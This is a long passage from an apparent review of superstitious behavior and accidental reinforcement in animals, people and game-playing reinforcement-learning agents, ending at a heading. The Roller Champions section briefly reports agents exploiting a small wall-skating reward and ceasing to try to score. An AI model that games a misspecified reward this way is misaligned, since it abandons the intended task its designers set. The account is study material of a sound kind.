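Timberlake and Lucas also did not give the birds a period of free food before the training, so they could not say how much the birds would have turned anyway. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, included such a period, using three pigeons and a behavior that none of them had shown before. They blackened the birds' heads with shoe polish so that two cameras could track them, and a computer recorded the head's position 30 times a second. After at least ten sessions of free food every 15 seconds, they trained the birds to raise their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimeters wide, near the back of the chamber. Then they made the food free again.

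At first the birds kept going to the sphere. In the second or third session they abruptly switched to moving back and forth at the feeder wall, as they had before the training. For a while the two patterns alternated. Eventually two of the birds combined them into a routine, moving toward the sphere after each meal and returning to the wall several seconds before the next one. The third bird's trips toward the sphere had almost stopped by the 18th session but partly recovered over the next nine.

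Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the food rewarded the whole sequence, including the useless trip at its beginning. They also point out that the food still depended partly on what the birds did, because the hopper stayed up for only five seconds and a bird already standing beside it ate sooner and got more. This contingency favored being at the wall at the end of the interval, but the birds could do anything just after a meal, which is when the trained habit survived. A simple leftover from training might have looked much the same in the first two birds. It would be less likely to fade and then recover, as the habit did in the third, though this evidence comes from only one bird.

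An experiment with people supported the idea that a reward can sustain an earlier, useless step. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, rewarded presses on one button at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds and never rewarded presses on a second button. Most participants pressed both. They stopped pressing the useless button when the experimenters added a changeover delay, which prevents a press from earning a reward until some time after a switch between buttons. The result fits accidental reinforcement, because the delay separated the useless presses from the reward. But the delay also made anyone who returned to the working button wait before they could earn a reward, and this alone could have discouraged the useless presses.

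Teachers use the same precaution. In *Are We Superstitious About "Superstitious" Behavior?* (Aubrey Daniels International), Andy Lattal, a psychologist who worked on the 1989 replication, describes a teacher who requires a short quiet period before recess so that recess does not reward loud talking.

### Free rewards as a treatment

Therapists have made the same change, from earned to free rewards, with people who hurt themselves or behave disruptively. Such behavior often persists because it brings attention or a break from a task. In a treatment called noncontingent reinforcement, the therapist gives the person the same attention or breaks on a timer. This would be risky if coincidences easily strengthened behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez retell an anecdote in which a listener at a 1997 conference called the approach unrealistic, probably with Skinner's pigeons in mind.

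The treatment works, however. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues that found it greatly reduced problem behavior, with an effect size of −1.58, or roughly one and a half standard deviations. Phillips and colleagues reviewed 27 consecutive uses and found the treatment generally effective when other people's reactions had been maintaining the behavior. When the behavior was rewarding in itself, therapists often had to add something else.

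Some versions of the treatment guard against rewards that follow the problem behavior by chance. In a 1993 study of three women who injured themselves, Vollmer and colleagues gave attention on a timer but withheld it after self-injury. The self-injury declined in all three, but the rule had removed many of the coincidences that might have sustained it. The rare cases in which free rewards seemed to strengthen problem behavior are more telling. Phillips and colleagues reported that the effect quickly reversed once therapists held back any reward due within a few seconds of the behavior. This suggests that accidental reinforcement does occur in treatment, though seldom.

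It is less clear why free rewards reduce the behavior. One explanation is extinction, since the behavior no longer brings anything extra. Another is that people who get plenty of attention want less of it. Neither explains what Lomas and colleagues saw in three boys with developmental disabilities, whose problem behavior got them breaks from instructions. The therapist still gave a 20-second break each time, but also gave each boy a favorite food and brief praise every 15 seconds. Problem behavior declined and the boys complied more, even though problem behavior still got them breaks. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think that free rewards may bring out other behavior, such as eating or looking for more food, which leaves less time for the problem behavior.

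Coincidence could instead have strengthened the boys' compliance if free rewards tended to follow it. Researchers who have checked for this pattern, with compliance or other useful behavior, have found no evidence of it. Rey and colleagues looked for accidental strengthening in nine college students. Three responded more for a time while rewards came at irregular intervals whatever they did, but none did so again when the experimenters repeated the condition. Overall, rewards were less likely just after the response than at other times. In most of this research, though, the observers recorded only a few kinds of behavior, so they could have missed a new, harmless ritual.

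The treatment results agree with experiments on contingency. In studies cited by Ingvarsson and Fernandez, a behavior declined when rewards came promptly after it but were just as likely at other times. Animals and people can therefore be sensitive to what happens when they do nothing.

Behavior can also persist under free rewards because the reward itself triggers it. Bloom and Esposito found that three-month-old infants vocalized about as much when an adult's attention was free as when it depended on their sounds. The infants vocalized just as much when the attention came only after five seconds without a sound, which accidental reinforcement would not explain. The attention itself probably made them vocalize.

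### Asking pigeons whether they caused an event

A decline in pecking is only indirect evidence that a pigeon can tell free food from earned food. In 1978 Killeen devised a more direct test, which Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe describe and repeat in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023). A pigeon pecked a lighted key in the middle of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the light off and lit two other keys, one on each side. At other times the apparatus made the same change. The pigeon could then earn food by pecking the right-hand key if its own peck had caused the change, or the left-hand key if the apparatus had.

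Killeen's pigeons correctly reported whether their own peck had caused a change on 80 to 90 percent of trials. They were more likely to report that they had caused it when it came soon after a peck, and they favored whichever answer brought the larger reward. Killeen argued that Skinner's explanation implied a "gross breakdown in an organism's ability to detect causality". Because his birds showed no such breakdown, he attributed superstitious behavior to bias.

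A bird that cannot detect a contingency gives the same mixture of answers whether or not it caused the event. A biased bird favors one answer, and may do so even if it can tell the difference. Gomes-Ng and colleagues separate the ability to detect a contingency from bias using two measures based on odds. The first, log d, averages the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer over the two types of trial, those on which the bird caused the event and those on which it didn't. The second, log b, does the same for the odds of answering "I did it". The table gives both measures for four imaginary birds, using base-10 logarithms.

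| Imaginary bird | Answers "I did it" when it caused the event | Answers "I did it" when it did not | log d (discrimination) | log b (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell, unbiased | 85% | 15% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cannot tell, unbiased | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot tell, biased | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Can tell, biased | 95% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last bird reports causing half of the events it did not cause, although it discriminates fairly well. Such a bias can earn a bird more food. Suppose that, given everything a pigeon has noticed, there is a 20 percent chance that its peck caused the change. If a correct "I did it" earns five grains and a correct "I didn't do it" earns one, the first answer brings an average of 1 grain and the second 0.8, so the bird does better by answering "I did it" even though that is wrong 80 percent of the time. Similarly, a hungry pigeon might keep pecking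 when food arrives regardless, because a useless peck takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a meal.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the test with six pigeons and three kinds of event: the middle key going dark, three seconds of food, and a three-second blackout. The event became due after an average of 30 seconds. On half of the trials it happened at the next peck, and on the other half it happened immediately. For three of the birds the right-hand key meant "I did it", and for the other three it meant the opposite. Each event was tested in a separate block of 30 daily sessions, with up to 80 trials per session.

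The pigeons were most accurate when the key simply went dark, less accurate after blackouts, and little better than chance after food. Extra training, in which only the correct answer lit up, raised accuracy somewhat, but the increase was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, Killeen and Smith had also found lower accuracy after food, and it fell further the longer the birds ate.

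All six birds favored the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. The experimenters suspected that the perches made this key easier to reach. They found no general tendency to answer "I did it" and concluded, like Killeen, that animals behave superstitiously when something biases them toward doing so, not simply because they cannot detect the real contingency.

This conclusion is more convincing for lights than for food. Skinner's pigeons received food, and after food the birds in this experiment could hardly tell whether they had caused it. Such an animal might not conclude that it had caused every meal, but when it did so wrongly, it would have trouble correcting the mistake. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that a pigeon may remember its answer by turning toward the correct key, and it has to turn away to eat. The food may also disturb its memory of what came before. If so, the bird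 could have registered the cause of the food when it arrived and lost track of it while eating, which would make the low accuracy less damaging to the conclusion. The delay before answering cannot fully explain the low accuracy, because blackouts lasted just as long as the food and disrupted accuracy less.

The pigeons' errors also suggest that coincidence could sometimes mislead them. When they had not caused the event, they tended to answer more accurately if more time had passed since their last peck, especially when the event was the key going dark. They evidently used closeness in time as one clue. It is usually a good clue, but it misleads a bird whose peck happens to come just before an unrelated event.

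### Random rewards for people and monkeys

People can judge their own influence on an outcome fairly well, at least when an experimenter asks them to. In a 1985 experiment cited by Gomes-Ng and colleagues, college students tapped a telegraph key and rated how much their tapping caused an outcome. Their ratings roughly matched the actual probability that a tap would produce it.

Some people develop useless habits when rewards arrive regardless of what they do. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) gave 20 undergraduates points on a counter, each accompanied by a red lamp, at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds. The students could operate three levers, none of which affected the points. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note in their review that only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior. That is 15 percent, compared with 75 percent of Skinner's pigeons (six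 of eight).

Even in those three, the points may not have strengthened a movement directly. A student may have noticed one coincidence, formed a theory about the levers and acted on it. To measure such beliefs, Aeschleman and colleagues asked some participants to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although nothing they did had any effect. Participants were most confident that they had found a method when they were trying to stop "bad" and it appeared only every six minutes or, in a second experiment, never. Anyone who tries to prevent something that hardly ever happens will seem to succeed. But the participants were rating their control, and these ratings do not show that any particular behavior became more frequent.

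Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, showed three rhesus monkeys two pictures at a time and rewarded some of their choices with drops of water. In each session the pictures came from two new sets of five. One set had a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked picture always brought water. The other set had no ranking, and water came at random. Trials with the two sets alternated unpredictably, and no cue showed the monkeys which set they were seeing.

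Under one reward schedule, a monkey choosing between unranked pictures had the same chance of getting water whichever one it chose. That chance tracked the monkey's recent success with the ranked pictures, so choices in both sets were rewarded about 75 percent of the time. The monkeys still chose as if the unranked pictures had an order. They consistently preferred some pictures, and their preferences from training predicted their choices between pairs they had not seen before.

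A second schedule discouraged preferences, because the monkeys got the most water by choosing all the pictures equally often. A picture that the monkey had chosen the last time brought water only 30 percent of the time, but its chance of reward rose to 51 percent after one trial without being chosen, 66 percent after two, and so on. The monkeys' preferences became weaker but did not disappear, and in two of the three monkeys they still carried over to new pairs. The unranked pictures now brought water 46 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ranked ones.

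Jin and colleagues compared the monkeys with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's estimate toward the reward received, and it usually picks the option with the higher estimate. Under the first schedule, the algorithm also developed an order among the unranked pictures, about as strong as the monkeys', though it carried over less well to new pairs. This order came from accidental reinforcement, because random rewards raised the estimates for some pictures and the algorithm then favored them. Under the second schedule, the algorithm formed no reliable order, because repeatedly choosing a picture lowered its reward. The monkeys' choices therefore need another explanation, at least under that schedule.

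Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have generalized from the ranked pictures and assumed that every set had an order. All three had worked with ranked sets before, two of them for several years. The monkeys were also about as likely to stick with an unranked picture after a failure as after a reward, as one might expect if they were following an assumed order. Gomes-Ng and colleagues are skeptical of this kind of explanation. Their pigeons had also earned rewards before, yet showed no general bias toward "I did it". But the two tasks are very different, and a monkey might expect pictures to have an order without believing that its own choices cause every reward.

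A simpler possibility is that the monkeys liked some pictures better than others. A stable preference would produce a consistent order, carry over to new pairs and survive a schedule that discouraged it. The Q-learning program had settings for learning speed, randomness of choice and bias toward the left or right, but none for preferring a particular picture. Its failure under the second schedule therefore rules out this simple kind of reward learning but does not show that the monkeys inferred an order. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not predict which order a monkey will adopt, and that an account of intrinsic preferences is still missing.

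People show the same persistence. In *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, participants chose among images under a schedule that made an option more likely to bring a reward after they had avoided it and less likely after they had chosen it. One group saw combinations of geometric shapes and the other saw natural images. Both groups developed a consistent order, with a marginally stronger effect for the shapes. Neither a Q-learning agent with optimized settings nor an agent that chose at random reproduced their responses. The difference between the groups is too small to show whether participants simply picked the images they found attractive, which might have produced a stronger order for the natural images.

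## Late rewards in dog training and in the laboratory

A dog trainer's reward depends on what the dog does, unlike food from a timer, but it usually arrives a little late. By the time an owner has found a treat for a dog that sat on command, the dog may have looked away or stood up, and the treat then follows that behavior more closely than it follows the sitting.

Many trainers deal with late rewards by using a clicker, a small device that makes a sharp sound. The trainer first pairs the click with food until the click itself works as a reward. In *Click... and Wait?*, Karen Pryor explains that the click marks the exact movement that earned the food, even one as brief as the flick of an ear, and bridges the time until the food arrives. The link between click and food is Pavlovian, and it lasts only as long as the trainer keeps pairing the two.

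In *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, Browne (2015) measured how late owners' rewards usually are by filming 15 owners at beginners' training classes for about an hour each. The films clearly captured 1,810 commands to sit or lie down. The dogs obeyed 53 percent of them, but owners gave rewards after only 22 percent of all the commands. In those 405 cases, praise came an average of 0.62 seconds after the response and food after 0.98 seconds. The slowest owners averaged 1.67 seconds for praise and 2.34 for food.

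One owner repeatedly told a dog to sit but rewarded it when it was lying down, because the dog changed position before the reward arrived. If the owner would have given the reward whether or not the dog lay down, the reward reinforced lying down by accident.

In the films, the more often dogs obeyed, the later their owners tended to praise them (a correlation of 0.61 across the 15 pairs). Browne suggests that owners may expect an experienced dog to hold its position for longer before they reward it.

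### A one-second delay

Browne then tested the effect of delay with a machine instead of the owner. Each dog was alone in a pen with two boxes that smelled of food. When the dog broke an infrared beam inside the yellow box, usually by putting its head in, a feeder beeped and dropped a small piece of food into a dish. The blue box did not trigger the feeder. The dogs had already learned to go to the dish when they heard the beep.

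Most dogs had one or two sessions of up to half an hour. Browne counted a dog as having learned if it responded ten times in a row with no more than five seconds between responses (six in the groups with a delay), or if a graph showed at least three minutes of steady responding. Dogs that failed with delayed food later tried again with immediate food. The average times in the table cover only dogs that met the ten-response standard.

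| Group (20 dogs in each) | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn | Learned later with immediate food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep and food at once | 12 (60%) | 9 min 18 s | Not applicable |
| Beep and food after 1 second | 5 (25%) | 24 min 38 s | 6 of 15 |
| Beep at once, food after 1 second | 8 (40%) | 29 min 52 s | 7 of 12 |

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. The difference in the number of learners across the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Comparing only the first two groups with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline. Browne also assigned dogs to groups according to how the equipment was set up at the time, not at random. Of the 111 dogs recruited, 51 dropped out because they were distressed, would not work for the food or put the equipment at risk, so the remaining 60 may not have been typical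 pets.

Lord (2012), in *Dog Behaviour*, found an effect in the same direction. In three studies, dogs had to touch a wand with their noses to get dry food. Delaying the food by two seconds slowed learning in all three, and some dogs did not learn at all. The effect held in the second study, where the dogs had gone longer without food, and in the third, which took place outdoors.

A delay of one second may matter because it gives a dog time to take its head out of the box. Browne suggests that the response and the food may then have become "non-contingent". In the sense used here, though, the food was still contingent on the response, because it came only after a visit to the box.

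Most of the dogs that never learned, with or without a delay, responded a few times at most and spent much of the session resting, so they do not seem to have learned a wrong habit instead. Three successful dogs developed odd ways of working the feeder. Two broke the beam with the long hair on their ears or neck, and the third chewed and licked the edge of the box and put a foot inside. Each dog may have found its method by chance, but these habits were not superstitious, because they did operate the feeder.

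The immediate beep made little difference, although it should have bridged the delay. Eight dogs learned with it and five without it, and those that learned with it took slightly longer on average. Browne suspected that some dogs paid more attention to the noise of the feeder, which came with the food. The earlier training may also have made the beep less effective, because the dogs had learned to expect food immediately after it.

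### Signals that owners do not intend

Dogs learn even when their owners deliver rewards a second or more late, and Browne examined whether the owners' movements could explain this. In another study, 21 owners taught 20 dogs new tasks, such as touching a foam ball on a pole, mostly at home. In 216 (75 percent) of the 287 rewarded trials that Browne could analyze, the first event after the dog's response was a movement by the owner, usually of the hand that would deliver the treat. The movement began an average of 0.31 seconds after the response. In the most common sequence, praise came next and the food arrived 1.40 seconds after the response.

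The movements also predicted food well, with food following in 94 percent of trials when a movement came first and 69 percent when praise or a click did. Browne concludes that the movements probably act as rewards in themselves and bridge the delay.

This is plausible but untested. Browne did not measure how well the dogs learned or compare owners who moved with owners who kept still. Anyone who feeds a dog by hand has to move first, so it was partly inevitable that movement came before food. But unintended signals could also explain two earlier studies, one with dogs and one with horses, in which a clicker gave no advantage over late food alone. The trainers in both studies fed the animals by hand, so even the animals that heard no click may have received a signal.

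A trainer's hand movement can also reward the wrong behavior. Pryor warns against clicking and then fumbling for a treat, because the sight of a hand moving toward the bag may become the reward. It would then strengthen whatever the dog is doing at that moment, such as wiggling or sniffing the ground.

### Pawing and barking after the click

Pryor also describes trainers deliberately making animals wait after the click. Jesus Rosales-Ruiz and his students at the University of North Texas trained sheep to touch a target for a click and a treat, then began standing still for five seconds after each click before giving the food. The sheep started doing things nobody had taught them, such as pawing the ground. They waited attentively when the students cut the wait to less than two seconds, but the new behavior returned when the students restored the longer wait. Two experienced trainers, Sherri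 Lippmann and Virginia Broitman, tried the five-second pause with their own dogs, which soon began to bark, among other things.

Accidental reinforcement could explain this. The food came five seconds after the click whatever the animal did, much as Skinner's pigeons were fed regardless of their behavior.

Pryor prefers another explanation, which she calls displacement behavior, in which an animal that cannot get what it wants turns to some other activity, usually one related to feeding or grooming. Frustration better explains why the dogs' new behavior appeared "right away", before many coincidences could have strengthened it. It also explains why the sheep's behavior appeared when the wait was long and stopped when it was shortened. A habit built by coincidence should have continued for a while after the wait became shorter, though Pryor's informal account gives no counts that would show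 a gradual decline.

Both explanations may be partly right. Frustration could produce the first bark, and food that arrives during the barking could then strengthen it. To find out, an experimenter would have to record what each animal was doing when the food came and check whether that behavior became more common on later trials.

### Learning with a thirty-second delay

Rats and pigeons can learn with much longer delays than those that hindered the dogs. Williams (1996), in *Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum*, describes experiments that Lattal and Gleeson published in 1990. They taught the animals to eat from a feeder but not to press a lever or peck a key. A response brought food after a delay of 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the experiment. Any further response during the wait restarted the delay, so food never came sooner after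 a response than the set time. Both species learned to respond, even though no light or tone signaled the delay.

Lattal and Gleeson also ruled out some simpler explanations. Animals that had a lever but received no food rarely pressed it, so time in the cage alone did not explain the responding. Animals that received food just as often, but regardless of what they did, did not keep responding. The contingency between response and food therefore mattered even when the two were far apart in time. Skinner had written in 1953 that reinforcement must be immediate to develop skill.

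The lever made a small noise when pressed, which might have worked like a trainer's click. In 1993, Critchfield and Lattal avoided this noise by having rats break a light beam near the back wall of the cage. The rats still learned when food was delayed, but they learned faster if a tone immediately followed the response. In a second experiment, rats seldom responded when the tone came without food, so the tone alone did not attract them. These results are better evidence for a bridging signal than Browne's comparison of dogs.

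Accidental reinforcement may even have helped some animals learn the right response. Browne cites a report by McNamara and colleagues that rats sometimes pressed a lever too weakly for the equipment to register. These presses did not restart the timer, so food could follow them closely. Weak presses are so similar to full ones that reinforcing the weak ones could also have made full presses more likely.

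The difference between rats and dogs may be smaller than these results suggest. Lattal and Gleeson kept their animals at 70 percent of normal weight, while Browne's dogs had gone without food for an average of just under six hours. The rats with a 30-second delay had 20 sessions, compared with one or two for most of the dogs. A very hungry rat that keeps moving will also perform the rewarded action by chance more often than a dog that lies down after a few minutes, so it will receive more food to learn from.

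### A lever that does nothing

An experiment with one lever can show that delaying food slows learning, but it gives the animal no wrong lever to press. In a 1992 study, Wilkenfield and colleagues gave rats two levers, only one of which produced food. They compared three rules, which Wilkenfield (1991) describes in *A Comparison of Three Procedures for the Establishment of a Novel Response*. Under one, extra presses during the delay had no effect. Under another, every press produced its own food after the delay. Under the third, the resetting rule, every press restarted the delay. The delays were 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and one more group had a resetting delay of 32 seconds.

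Rats learned to press the working lever under every rule and at every delay. According to Williams, only the groups with resetting delays of 16 and 32 seconds learned significantly more slowly than rats that received immediate food. But under the resetting rule, rats often pressed the useless lever at least as much as the working one.

Accidental reinforcement is one possible reason, because presses on the useless lever did not restart the delay. With a 16-second delay, a rat could press the working lever, press the useless one 15 seconds later and receive food one second after that. If credit fades by a factor of 0.8 per second, as in the earlier example of an eligibility trace, the useless press gets about 28 times as much credit as the press that produced the food.

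But food might also make a hungry rat more active, so that it presses whatever is available. Or the useless lever may have helped the rat wait by giving it something to do that did not postpone its food. In a 1971 experiment by Schwartz and D. R. Williams, pigeons received food only if they waited six seconds before pecking a key. They obtained 4 percent of the available food when that was the only key, but eventually 70 percent when they could also peck a second, useless key. Pecking the second key was not really superstitious, since it kept the birds from pecking the first one too soon.

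Williams tested these explanations in three new rats, using a resetting delay of 30 seconds. For two of them, pressing the useless lever had no effect during the first 45 sessions, so food could immediately follow a press. After that, any press on the useless lever in the last ten seconds of the delay postponed the food, which prevented close coincidences. If coincidences had been maintaining the pressing, it should have declined, but one rat pressed slightly more and the other did not change. All three rats pressed the useless lever little by the end of this phase, so there was not much pressing left to reduce, but many sessions of possible coincidences had not created a lasting habit.

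Williams suggests that these rats pressed the useless lever less than those in the 1992 study because they were hungrier, weighing 70 rather than 80 percent of their normal weight, and therefore more responsive to their surroundings. The experiment used only three rats. Its result makes accidental reinforcement an unlikely explanation for their behavior but does not rule it out in the earlier study.

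### When a delay slows learning and when it misdirects it

Whether a delay misdirects learning may depend on how consistently the animal behaves while it waits. With the same fading factor of 0.8, an act one second before a meal gets about seven times as much credit as a press of the working lever ten seconds before it. The act keeps this full advantage if the rat does the same thing every time. But if the rat chooses its last act at random from ten possibilities, each one gets on average only about three-quarters as much credit as the press.

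In the first case, the delay slows learning because the press gets little credit for the reward, though still more than any other single behavior. In the second case, the animal learns the wrong behavior because of the delay, like the dog that lay down before each reward for sitting. A second lever beside the first also gives a rat something obvious to do repeatedly. Skinner's feedback loop can turn the first case into the second.

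This calculation leaves out what happens if a rat also presses the useless lever without having pressed the working one. No food follows, and a learner sensitive to contingency can use this to correct its mistake. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* found that delays slowed learning but that every group of rats still distinguished the working lever from the useless one. Rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a small region deep in the brain, learned as well as other rats when food was immediate but worse when it was delayed. Learning from delayed food therefore seems to depend partly on a region that is not needed for learning from immediate food.

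Earlier rewards can also misdirect an animal. In another of Williams's experiments, four rats spent 30 sessions in which the first lever they pressed each day produced food. Williams then reversed the rule, so that the first lever did nothing and the other produced food. With a 30-second delay before the food, the rats kept pressing mainly the first lever. They did better when Williams cut the delay to ten seconds and then five, and at five seconds all four pressed the working lever more than the other in most sessions. When Williams restored the 30-second delay, the rats pressed the useless lever more often again.

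Coincidence is a poor explanation for this mistake, because pressing the useless lever shortly before food was due postponed the food. Pressing that lever had once been correct, and the long delay made it harder for the rats to detect that the rule had changed. Pigeons made a similar mistake when Williams switched the working key every one to three sessions and delayed the food by ten seconds. On the first day after a switch, they mostly pecked the key that had worked the day before. By the third day with the same working key, they clearly favored it.

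Dog trainers can avoid most of these problems by shortening the delay. Pryor describes an exercise in which Kathy Sdao, a fellow trainer, has people quickly drop a handful of beans into a cup, one at a time. They learn to have treats in hand before a session begins and to restock between behaviors, not while the dog is waiting.

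## Game-playing agents that learned useless or fragile habits

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of computer-controlled players for a sports video game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena. A player must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before the goal opens for the team. Passing a checkpoint earned a reward of 0.05 times the checkpoint's number, and each point scored earned 2. To encourage teamwork, the developers gave every reward to the whole team. They also penalized the team whenever its opponents earned a reward.

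An agent could receive 2 points for a teammate's goal while it was jumping on the far side of the arena, and training would then strengthen the jump. The developers wrote that this made the agents "susceptible to superstition". To prevent it, they increased the batch size, which is the amount of play that training averages over before it changes the policy.

Averaging should help for the same reason that it slows the drift model. Suppose a teammate scores in half of all episodes, whether or not the agent jumps. With ten episodes that include a jump and ten that don't, the difference between the two scoring rates has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points from chance alone. With 1,000 episodes of each kind, it falls to about 2 points, so jumping gets little undeserved credit.

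Sharing rewards adds to the noise. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, argue that in a large team an agent's reward may be a poor guide to the value of its own actions. By a rough calculation, if n players' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, an agent that learns from their total needs about n times as many episodes to detect the effect of its own actions as it would if it learned from its own reward alone. In Roller Champions n would be six, since the opponents' successes count as penalties.

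Shared rewards can also help by reinforcing useful work that earns nothing by itself. In one of Radke and colleagues' examples, agents can collect a reward in one place only after one of them has visited another place to switch it on. A lone agent gets nothing at the moment it visits the switch, but an agent with teammates gets a share of whatever they are collecting at the time, so it learns to visit the switch more often.

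Ubisoft's developers say in one sentence that a larger batch prevented superstition, but they don't give the batch sizes, compare agents trained with different ones, or describe a superstitious habit that disappeared. They also credit "action masking", which stops an agent from choosing actions that are impossible at that moment. An impossible action changes nothing in the game, so any reward that follows it is a coincidence. Before the developers added masking, training was unstable, and agents trained with penalties ended up doing nothing. This is some evidence that masking helped, but it doesn't show that superstition had been the problem.

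Another failure in the same project came from a misspecified reward, which a larger batch would not have fixed. The developers wanted the agents to skate on the arena's walls, so they gave the ball carrier up to 0.003 points for doing it. The agents learned to collect these points and stopped trying to score. Agents trained without this reward learned to skate on the walls anyway, to avoid their opponents.

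### Four deceptive games

Iskander and colleagues cite an earlier paper on superstition in game-playing agents, *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019). In it, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues tested advantage actor-critic (A2C), then a widely used training method, on four small games whose rewards lead away from the best strategy. They trained five agents on each game or level, for five million frames each. For comparison, they ran six planning programs, which were not trained but could simulate the results of their moves.

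| Game | The trap | What the trained agents did | Their average score | Best planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | Taking a nearby path with few coins closes off a path with more | Took the nearby path | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| WaferThinMints | Nine mints earn a point each, but a tenth kills the player and costs 20 points | Rushed to the first mints, then avoided others until trapped | −6.2 | 8.8 |
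| Flower | Seeds are worth nothing at first but grow into flowers worth ten points | Ran a faster and faster circuit, picking flowers before they had grown | 229 | 605 |
| Invest | Paying a banker costs points now but brings back more later | Used only the quickest banker and waited for it in a far corner | 70 | 190 |

"Superstition" is the wrong word for most of this behavior. Collecting the coins, mints and flowers did earn the agents points, but they settled for a smaller reward or failed to learn when a good action became a bad one. In Flower, the agents' scores fell as they became quicker at picking, because the flowers no longer had time to grow. The rewards were not misspecified, since a player with the highest score would have played exactly as the designers intended. Despite the paper's title, Bontrager and colleagues apply the word "superstition" only to the game Invest.

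The game Invest has three bankers. The green one takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps, the red one takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and the blue one takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. Per time step, the red banker is about twice as profitable as the green one. At the start of training, the agents bumped into all three at random and scored fairly well. The immediate loss of points then taught them to avoid the blue banker, then the red one and finally the green one. Later they returned to the green banker but developed an odd habit: after investing, all five agents ran to a corner on the far right and waited until the banker came back. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom.

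The agent's trip to the corner did nothing to bring the payout and delayed the next investment. Bontrager and colleagues suppose that the agent first wandered there by chance and received the payout while in the corner, so training strengthened the trip as well as the investment. They compare this to Skinner's pigeons. Rats that press a useless lever while they wait for delayed food are a closer match, because the agent's payout depended on something it had done earlier.

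All five agents ran to the same side of the board, which coincidence alone does not explain. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk took about as long as the green banker's delay, so an agent could have used its position to judge when the payout was due. An agent that stood still would have seen much the same screen throughout the wait. The walk may therefore have made it easier to learn that paying the banker led to a reward. In that case, only the choice between the top and bottom corners was accidental. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that on a larger board the agents might also have learned to use the slower bankers. Testing this would show whether the length of the walk matters.

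### Habits that fail off the usual route

The agents in WaferThinMints seemed to decide when to eat partly by where they were, although a bar on the screen showed how full they were. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives a general explanation for such habits, called policy confounding. Once an agent settles on a route, anything that regularly accompanies the route also predicts the reward, and the agent may come to rely on it.

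The main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same color at the other end. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

At first the agent moves mostly at random, so it can't infer the signal's color from its location and has to remember it. It then learns the shortest routes, going up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple. From then on, an agent on the upper route must have seen green, so it can forget the signal and head for the goal for its current route. This works perfectly until Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route to the other and leaves it unable to choose the right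 goal.

Suau and colleagues checked that the agents had stopped using the signal by switching the color in an agent's memory and measuring how much its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the color mattered most near the end of the upper route. By 100,000 steps, it no longer mattered there but had become more important at the start, where the agent chose its route.

The formal definition compares what an agent normally experiences with what would happen if someone intervened. Let s be the full state of the game and Φ(s) the part of it that the agent uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and some action a,

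R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if a similar difference exists in the probabilities of what the agent will observe next. On the left is the reward when the agent has reached Φ(s) by its usual behavior. On the right, "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) directly while the rest of the state may take any compatible value. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns 1 point. An agent that someone places there may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

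On the usual route the agent's moves do earn the reward, so these habits are not superstitious in the sense used here. The agent has learned an effective behavior but ties it to the wrong cue. More data weakens the effect of accidental reinforcement, because coincidences average out, but it does not help an agent that always follows the same route and gets the same misleading evidence every time.

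Suau and colleagues therefore looked for ways to vary the agents' experience. They compared PPO, the training method that Ubisoft used, with DQN, which stores past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. They tested both in altered versions of three gridworlds that forced the agents off their usual routes. PPO agents improved at first and then got worse as they settled on one route. DQN agents kept doing well because their store still contained many other routes. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN agents got worse too.

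Random actions also helped in the maze. DQN agents with the small store did well if they kept choosing a random action 10 percent of the time, and PPO agents did well if random actions replaced 20 percent of their own. But random actions did not solve the problem in Key2Door, another gridworld, where the agent must pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training the agent always passes the key before it reaches the door, so it can treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key. The test starts the agent near the door without the key.

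All three gridworlds are deliberately simple, but Suau and colleagues point to earlier signs of policy confounding in more complex settings. Some Atari games run identically every time, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of actions. Other agents used a game's timer or the clouds in the background as cues. Agents controlling simulated bodies failed when they started in postures that their usual movements never produced.

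### Testing batch size

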